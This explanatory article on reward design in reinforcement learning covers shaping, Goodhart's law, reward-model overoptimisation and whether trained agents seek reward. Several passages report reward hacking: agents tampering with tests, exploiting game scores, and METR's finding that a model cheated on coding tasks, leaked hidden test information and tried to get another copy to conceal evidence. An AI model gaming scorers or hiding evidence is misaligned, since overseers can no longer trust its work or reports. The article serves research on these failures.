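Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

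[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term except the last cancels in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the run continues forever and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). If the run ends, the total is the same provided that Φ is zero in the final state.

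The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that the agent is penalised for moving away.

For the delivery robot, let Φ be 10 at the door and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the door now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it in either direction loses 10. A round trip from the junction earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so shuttling again gains nothing. Going to the ward earns 9 + 0.9 × (10 − 10) = 9, the same as before shaping.

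Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy under some choice of transitions and rewards. Designers who know their environment well may still be able to use such a reward without changing the best policy, as with the bonus of 1.

### The same optimum, a different learned policy

The theorem concerns how policies rank, but an imperfect learner may not find the top-ranked one. Potential-based shaping can help such a learner, have no effect on it, or make it fail.

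Potential-based shaping doesn't change exact policy gradients, because it only shifts expected return by a constant. If turning back ends the episode, the robot's expected return is still 4(1 − p) + 9pq for any potential at the door, and a robot at the shelf stays there. The plain bonus of 5 frees the robot because the robot keeps the bonus even if it turns back. Potential-based shaping later subtracts the bonus, so it leaves the best policy unchanged but also can't remove this local optimum.

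Shaping does help tabular Q-learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ. The unshaped robot needed about 400 episodes on average to reach the ward for the first time. With Φ = 10 at the door, the shaped robot first turns right by chance after about 20 episodes, and its estimate for turning right rises to 9. It turns back at the door once, loses 10, and will probably push through on its next visit. If training lasts 100 episodes, the shaped robot will probably deliver to the ward and the unshaped one to the shelf, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

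A badly chosen potential can do the opposite. In the earlier two-armed bandit, the learner uses the natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, pulling the bad arm changes nothing and pulling the good arm makes that arm more likely, so every run ends on the good arm. Setting Φ = −1 in the only state adds 1 to the reward for each pull, which has the same effect as the earlier baseline of −1. With the same starting point and step size, about half the runs now end on the bad arm, even though the shaping satisfies the theorem.

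The argument also fails when the planning horizon is short. If an agent compares plans only d steps long, the cancellation leaves γᵈΦ(s_d), which depends on where each plan ends. The agent then heads for states with a high potential. Whether this helps or misleads it depends on how well Φ estimates what those states lead to.

### Giving a limited agent a different goal

One line of research concludes that if a learner will not reach the best policy anyway, designers should choose the reward that leads it to the best behaviour it can learn, even if that reward changes which policy is optimal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimal reward framework and motivate it with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but an animal that also finds food rewarding may reproduce more successfully than one rewarded only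 by offspring. If π_L(R) is the policy that a given agent learns from reward R, the optimal reward is the R that maximises U(π_L(R)). It depends on the agent as well as the task, in line with Leike and colleagues' remark about tailoring rewards to a learner's shortcomings.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designers want the agent to eat as many worms as possible, so the plain reward is 1 for each worm. In one experiment, the agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. It could plan many steps ahead, but its model treated each observation as the complete state.

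The adjusted reward added a second component, which was close to 1 for an action the agent had not taken recently in its current location and 0 for one it had just taken there. Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led the agent to eat the most worms, and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second component.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, plain reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
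| Random moves | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, adjusted reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the plain reward, the limited agent did far worse than random movement, probably because it kept returning to the corridor where it had first found a worm, the only place its model predicted food. The next worm was always in another corridor. The adjusted reward made the agent search all three. This reduced the gap between its performance and that of the agent that tracks the worm from about 0.115 worms per step to 0.041, even though the adjusted reward describes the task much less accurately.

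The benefit disappears as the agent improves. In another experiment, the agent could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward was. With a planning depth of eight or more, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the plain reward produced the best behaviour. The adjusted rewards helped only at depths between these, where they sometimes improved behaviour as much as planning at least two steps further would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

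Designers who upgrade the agent should therefore reconsider its reward. With the weights of 0.989 and 0.147, a strong optimiser would earn far more from varied movement than from worms, so keeping those weights could make a previously helpful reward harmful.

This approach also depends on keeping the adjusted reward separate from the measure of success. Sorg and colleagues judged every candidate reward by the number of worms eaten. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running, again to serve the designer's objective. Practitioners do not always keep the two separate. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 15 of 24 respondents had plotted some performance metric while refining their reward, but six had plotted the return under the reward they were changing. That return may rise only because the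 new reward is easier to earn.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design rewards. All had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasted 200 steps, and the score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

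The experts chose an algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have used the score itself as the reward, giving 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of the experts used a shaped reward instead.

To separate bad rewards from bad learning, the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly. For 53% of the experts, that policy failed the task in at least one placement of food and water. One expert had chosen these values:

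| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these values is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step without ever eating. This is true even though the ordering looks sensible, since the agent should be neither hungry nor thirsty. Another expert's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. It worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. When the food is three steps away, the agent reaches it before getting thirsty on about 73% of trips. At nine steps, this falls to 39%, and waiting at the water earns more reward.

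Most experts (83%) chose values by judging how good each state was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, or that the agent might visit some states much more often than others. The researchers consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Designers may be tempted to shape rewards when a learner is weak, but these experts shaped theirs, and made mistakes, even though the learners could manage without shaping.

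The study also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learner and works badly with others. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier placements, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the figure suggests, because the required difference was only 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. The tests also replaced each expert's own algorithm and settings, so they do not show that the final reward had worked better with the originals.

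A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 107 rewards that the experts had tried, all valid in the easier placements, and used each to train agents with PPO, A2C (an actor-critic method), DDQN (a deep-network version of Q-learning) and Q-learning itself. They then ranked the rewards by total score under each algorithm and measured the correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms, so a reward's success with one algorithm was a poor predictor of its success with another. Changing only γ had a similar effect. Across 5,196 rewards, the rankings for Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07.

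The most extreme reward scored 232,055 points with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers chose it for its large difference, so luck probably exaggerated the contrast. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the difference was still large, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, or 28 and 3 steps without hunger per episode. Luck also affects the rankings because each score averages only ten runs, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher. The scores cover all of training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

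Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learner. This fits well with the optimal reward framework, but it requires a usable measure of the task, and the study covers only one small environment where such a measure exists.

### Means treated as ends

Where no such measure exists, designers often learn the reward from people's choices, and the learned reward can include bonuses for progress that nobody meant to add. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains how this happens. A person choosing between two situations usually considers what each will lead to, but a common method of reward learning assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within the situations themselves. If the person compares single steps from the same state, the method attributes the whole value of what follows to the next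 state itself.

The paper's example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a reward of M. When the agent tries to move from the waiting state, it reaches the stepping stone with probability ε. From there it can stay or move to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the waiting state.

With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, an agent that always moves spends ten steps waiting on average, then one step at the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 10 = 9 every 12 steps, or 0.75 per step, which is the best possible average. The value of a state measures how far ahead of this average the agent gets by starting there instead of in the waiting state. At the goal, it collects 10 in a step that would earn 0.75 on average, so the value is 9.25. At the stepping stone, it first loses 1 in a step that would earn 0.75 on average, so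 the value is 9.25 − 1.75 = 7.5.

The learned reward is therefore 0, 7.5 and 9.25 for the three states, up to a constant. Always moving earns a learned reward of (7.5 + 9.25)/12 ≈ 1.4 per step, while staying at the stepping stone earns 7.5. The best policy for the learned reward stays there forever, and its average true reward is −1, the worst possible.

The reward learned from comparisons of longer sequences is a mixture of true reward and value. The next table shows what happens when value makes up a share β of that mixture.

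| Share of value, β | Learned reward at stepping stone | Learned reward at goal | Average learned reward, always moving | Average learned reward, staying at stepping stone | True average of the best policy for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 9.85 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 9.81 | 0.91 | 1.13 | −1 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 9.25 | 1.40 | 7.50 | −1 |

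The change comes at a share of about 22%. The paper proves that any fixed share, however small, is enough if M is large and ε is small. It identifies two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can only rarely visit high-reward states, and it can linger in states with high value but low reward.

This failure can occur even with a perfect learner, because the theorems concern the optimal policy for the learned reward. A learner that got stuck on the policy of always moving would do the task perfectly. Imperfect learners matter only for one of the causes the paper lists, where designers deliberately reward intermediate steps to speed up learning.

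The learned reward includes the level of value at every step, while potential-based shaping adds the change in value. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares these two forms. In the three-state example, adding the change in value to the true reward would be harmless. The changes cancel over each full cycle and are zero while the agent stays at the stepping stone, so the averages remain 0.75 and −1. In practice, the learned changes also have to be accurate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites 2024 experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when trained on a learned approximation of this kind of reward.

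A similar failure has already occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung, because it was rewarded for being close to success and finishing the level would have ended the game. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward is based on professionals' choices between transcripts. Good therapy begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so and builds up to longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, it can get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient, who would then leave. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the therapist might still be rewarded for some other intermediate step.

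## When the reward is wrong: how stopping short of the optimum can help or harm

A learner that stops short of the best policy for a faulty reward can do the task better than one that finds that policy. The mug robot did the task better with policy A or C than with policy B, which earned the most reward, so the second term of the identity was negative. Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a faulty reward often helps with the task at first and harms it later.

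### Two directions in a space of policies

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function has one direction in this solid along which return rises fastest. If the utility U is also a sum of rewards for single steps, it has a direction too, and the angle between the two directions measures how much R and U disagree. When the angle is zero, R and U rank all policies identically.

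Suppose a chatbot can give a long, a short or an off-topic reply. The specified reward R is 1 for long replies, 0.8 for short ones and 0 for off-topic ones. Users prefer short replies, so U is 0.3, 1 and 0 respectively. The polytope is a triangle with one kind of reply at each corner. The learner starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises R fastest.

| Point on the path | Long | Short | Off-topic | R | U |
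|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Edge of the triangle | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Best policy for R | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

At first, the learner mostly removes off-topic replies, so U rises with R. When none are left, it has reached an edge of the triangle and can raise R only by replacing short replies with long ones, which lowers U. Full optimisation leaves a gap of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Stopping at the edge adds a second term of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, which reduces the gap to 0.39.

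In larger problems, the path hits one face after another and changes direction each time. U may keep rising after the first turn, but it could start to fall at any later one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that R rises more and more slowly per unit of distance along such a path. The path therefore points further and further away from R's direction, which makes a fall in U more likely late in training.

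Real algorithms do not follow this path exactly. Softmax policy gradient, for example, moves rare actions very slowly. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow the path roughly, but their experiments vary the amount of optimisation in other ways. In one, the learner maximises R plus an entropy bonus, and a smaller bonus means more optimisation. In the chatbot example, as the weight of the bonus falls, U rises from 0.43 to a peak of 0.54, at a weight of about 0.45, and then drops to 0.3.

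### What early stopping saves and costs

Designers who could measure U would stop when it began to fall. Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for designers who know only R and an upper limit θ on the angle between R and U. At each step, the designers divide the gain in R by the distance the policy has moved through the polytope, and they stop once this rate drops below sin θ times the rate in R's own direction. Past that point, at least one utility within angle θ of R would fall.

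In the chatbot example, the angle is 54°, and sin 54° is 0.81. The rate along the edge is 19% of the full rate, so the rule stops the learner when it reaches the edge. The rule would let it continue only if the designers were sure the angle was below 11°.

The rule would also stop there if users preferred long replies, with a U of 1 for long replies and 0.3 for short ones. This utility is only 32° from R, so the designers cannot rule it out. Continuing would then raise U from 0.69 to 1, so stopping would forgo a gain of 0.31, equal to the loss it prevented before.

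To find out how often true return falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and problems with random transitions. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting falls of any size. In follow-up experiments, the average fall was only about 1% to 3% of the range between the worst and best returns. Falls were larger when the angle was wider and slightly larger when γ was higher, but the number of states made no clear difference.

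The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it usually stopped too soon. The table gives the loss of true return for the experiments with an entropy bonus.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Stopping early raised true return in some runs, but on average it lowered true return in every type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in true return is essential. Their results also concern only policies found by value iteration, where a less optimised policy was a more random version of a good one. A learner stuck at a local optimum or on a plateau may behave quite differently.

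The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than θ. In the discussion of a blog post about the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that the real problem is generalisation. If R is within ε of U for every outcome, maximising R brings U within 2ε of its maximum. He argued that the serious failures happen when optimisation leads to situations where R no longer resembles U, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that current policies rarely reach. Two rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour can therefore have a large angle between them. This answers the objection in theory, but it means designers cannot estimate θ from ordinary behaviour alone.

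### Over-optimised reward models

The classic measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

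They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

d · (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how soon errors in the proxy outweigh the gains. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e ≈ 2.7 times as large, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

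If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 and falls to zero at a divergence of 148. If β is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1 at a divergence of 106. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the proxy. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so the policy can move further before its gold score starts to fall.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The model generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The fitted curve was d · (α − βd). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

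Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score and never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern, such as being largest in the unusual answers that optimisation favours.

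In these experiments, the drift penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but did not improve the score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the methods' win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct training on preferences and selection among sampled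 answers.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score, but they had no clean formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, and the designers learn about them only through M pairwise comparisons. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

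σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, and only more comparisons can. Even those help slowly. If p is one half, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 40%.

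Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The data clearly support slow growth, but for this proxy they hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas.

The theory explains why gains in gold reward level off better than it explains why they fall. In its main construction, the proxy reward for each answer is the answer's average gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy further cannot lower the expected gold reward, so a fall requires a proxy that does not correctly estimate this average from the data. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so they did not test the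 effect of the learner.

### When the exploit is easier than the task

Stopping early helps only if the learner gets better at the task before it learns a way around the task. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for repairing a program, 0.9 for tampering with the tests, and 0 for any other attempt. It starts by tampering 1% of the time and repairing 0.01% of the time. With softmax policy gradient, exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4, it tampers 95% of the time after about 185 updates. Repairing takes over only after about 37 million updates.

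If only repairs are useful to the designers, stopping training before the agent learns to repair leaves them with a useless agent. The reward ranks repairing highest, so the first term of the identity is zero and the whole gap comes from missing the optimum. A reward that is wrong only about which behaviour ranks second can therefore do great harm when the learner is weak.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known real exploit. In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the way. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

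DeepMind (2020) describes circling as the optimal policy under this reward, but OpenAI's comparisons support only the claim that the loop scores more than completing the course normally. A loop with fewer crashes, or a different route, might have scored more. If the rules allowed it, the boat might also have earned the most points by circling for most of the race and then finishing.

Suppose U is 1 if the boat finishes and 0 if it does not. If the highest-scoring policy never finishes, the first term is 1, and a better optimiser would not reduce the gap. If the highest-scoring policy circles and then finishes, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so a better optimiser would close the gap. The observed agent would behave the same way in both cases, so we could not tell from its score alone which case applies.

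Some loops are clearly not optimal. According to Pan and colleagues, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) mentions agents in several Atari games that repeat a poor route for a small recurring reward. The paper also describes agents that learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall, because random play there loses far more points than it gains. In Tennis, the agent does not serve. If the designers want a high score, the reward is accurate in these games, and the whole gap between learned behaviour and the intended task is regret.

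### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

A more capable agent can also exploit flaws in the reward that a weaker agent could not. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Networks of different sizes were trained on each faulty reward and then scored on the true reward. For five of the nine, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these five cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

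In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 25 metres per second if one car waits, and all 21 travel at 20 if it merges. Leaving it on the ramp raises the average speed of the 21 cars from 20 to about 23.8, but that car never arrives.

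In most of the environments tested, the faulty rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even among the trained policies' own episodes, so they were not obviously bad. Training time mattered as well as model size. In Riverraid, one reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training on it first raised and then lowered the true reward.

Four of the faulty rewards did not reduce performance on the true aim as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks survived longer and so scored more points, which was the true aim. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

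A small network can therefore be a safeguard by accident, because it cannot represent the exploit or does not learn it. This protection may disappear without much warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but every detector they tested performed poorly on at least one of the five subtasks.

Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But the team compared only two sizes, and both policies were already fluent language models, so even the smaller one may have been able to produce every kind of answer that the proxy overrated. Pan and colleagues trained specialised controllers and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending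 on the task. Neither team measured how far its policies were from the best return under the faulty reward.

### Exploited scorers in 2026

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

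METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent setup. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

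| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The wording of prompts and instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

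The results show that a very capable model often exploits a scorer, but not how close its training came to an optimum. METR tested the finished model using METR's own tasks and scoring. Calculating regret would require the training reward and the highest return any policy could earn under it. The model might cheat because training had almost maximised a reward it could earn by cheating. Or, like the coding agent that tampered with tests, it might have settled on cheating because honest solutions were harder to find.

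Exploits can also be too hard for a learner to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Getting models to hack the reward through reinforcement learning was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In supervised training, the GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The same faulty reward could therefore produce honest work from one starting model and exploits from another.

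Less visible cheating could mean that a policy solves the tasks honestly, but it could also mean that the policy exploits the scorer more skilfully, in which case the gap might not be smaller. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If later models showed far less visible misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

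## What a suboptimal policy can be said to pursue

People often say that a model that exploits its scorer wants reward. This description matters because it predicts behaviour in new situations. Unlike an agent that wants the task done, an agent that wants reward would skip the task whenever it could get the reward without doing it.

### Does training make an agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally do not pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally. A later edit limits the essay to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the environment.

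In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the parts of the robot's network that lead it to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in training has made that result attractive to it. A robot that cares about getting rubbish into the bin would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer collects rubbish.

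The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this description in November 2022 as "not true in general". The earlier bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 is a counterexample. With a baseline of 0.85, pulling the second-best arm gives a reward of 0.7 but makes the agent less likely to pull that arm again. The correction doesn't undermine his conclusion, which needs only the weaker claim that training shapes what the agent does in the kinds of situation it has met.

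Turner argues that if the convergence theorems applied, learning would force an agent to seek out any large reward, however distant, much as value iteration would send a person across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. He says the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit", because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. This claim is too strong for agents that train in simulation, where a fatal mistake only restarts the episode, and for language models, which can safely sample thousands of bad answers. Small probabilities and limited training budgets are better reasons to doubt convergence.

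Even guaranteed convergence to an optimal policy would not always produce a reward optimiser. If the robot cannot reach the button during training, wanting binned rubbish and wanting button presses lead to the same behaviour, so a policy with either goal can be optimal. If it can reach the button, and pressing it is easier than collecting rubbish, every optimal policy presses it, and convergence would produce a reward optimiser.

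Turner allows for exceptions. A robot that hits the button by accident early in training may learn to press it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the robot can predict the consequences. He also accepts that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, since reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common. He had not analysed models pretrained on text. Current chatbots are pretrained on text and then trained on many tasks, so the essay's case is weakest for the systems people most often ask about.

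### Selection for high scores

In the first comment on the essay, Paul Christiano replied that training still favours policies that score well. He argued that once a system understands the world well enough, choosing actions it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time, although he agrees that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything.

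The essay gives two answers to this kind of argument. The first is that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness, yet did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. This shows that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it, but it does not show how often it will. The second is that selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object. This answer works only while reward and the task are perfectly correlated, which Christiano calls "an extremely strong condition".

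Suppose a rater rewards the correct answer to 95% of questions but shares a common misconception on the other 5% and rewards a particular wrong answer. A policy that always answers correctly earns 0.95 on average, while one that always gives the answer the rater believes earns 1. The model can discover this difference just by giving the popular wrong answer now and then. If the designers want correct answers, the truthful policy has no gap to the task, even though its regret is 0.05. The policy that follows the rater has no regret, but it answers 5% of questions wrongly, so its gap is 0.05.

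In the discussion, Lukas Finnveden similarly found Turner's picture plausible if reward departs from the overseer's wishes only when the AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if small departures are always present. Steve Byrnes pointed out that after a few episodes in which reward accompanies the task, an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both. Details of the algorithm, such as regularisation, could then favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

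Turner and Jacob Cannell disagreed about what an agent trained to fetch raspberries for a reward of 1 would do if it learned of a blueberry with a reward of 100. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the blueberry if it could predict that eating it would change what it wants. Cannell answered that such an agent could also predict the larger reward and would eat the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would do so. The outcome depends on whether the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward or by values it learned from raspberries, and designers can build either kind.

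Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* puts the burden of proof on people who expect training to fall short in a convenient way. It considers models that "play the training game" by doing whatever earns reward, including exploiting the evaluators' biases and ignorance. Anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this claims to know a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal. The appendix asks that researchers first predict such shortfalls correctly many times. They have had some success in small mazes, where Brown and Young predicted many of their agents' preferences from the order of training, but this does not show that they can predict what a powerful model will fail to learn.

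### A simple algorithm can train a network that seeks reward

Restricting the argument to simple algorithms does not rule out reward-seeking networks, because a network may learn a more sophisticated procedure than the algorithm that trains it. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and their payout rates have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull. REINFORCE can train a network that receives no inputs to prefer one lever. After a swap, that network keeps pulling the wrong lever until further training reverses its preference.

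If the network has a memory and sees its past choices and payouts, the best policy tracks the probability that the current lever is the worse one. After a long run of wins, one loss raises this probability to 5%, a second raises it to 20%, and a third to 51%, so the best policy switches after three losses in a row. A network that has learned this rule will switch even if its weights never change again.

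REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the network it trains can behave as though it had one and use past rewards to obtain more. This doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A test would have to separate the payout from the signal that indicates it, for example by letting the network choose between a lever that pays out and one that only displays a win.

### Overseers and off switches

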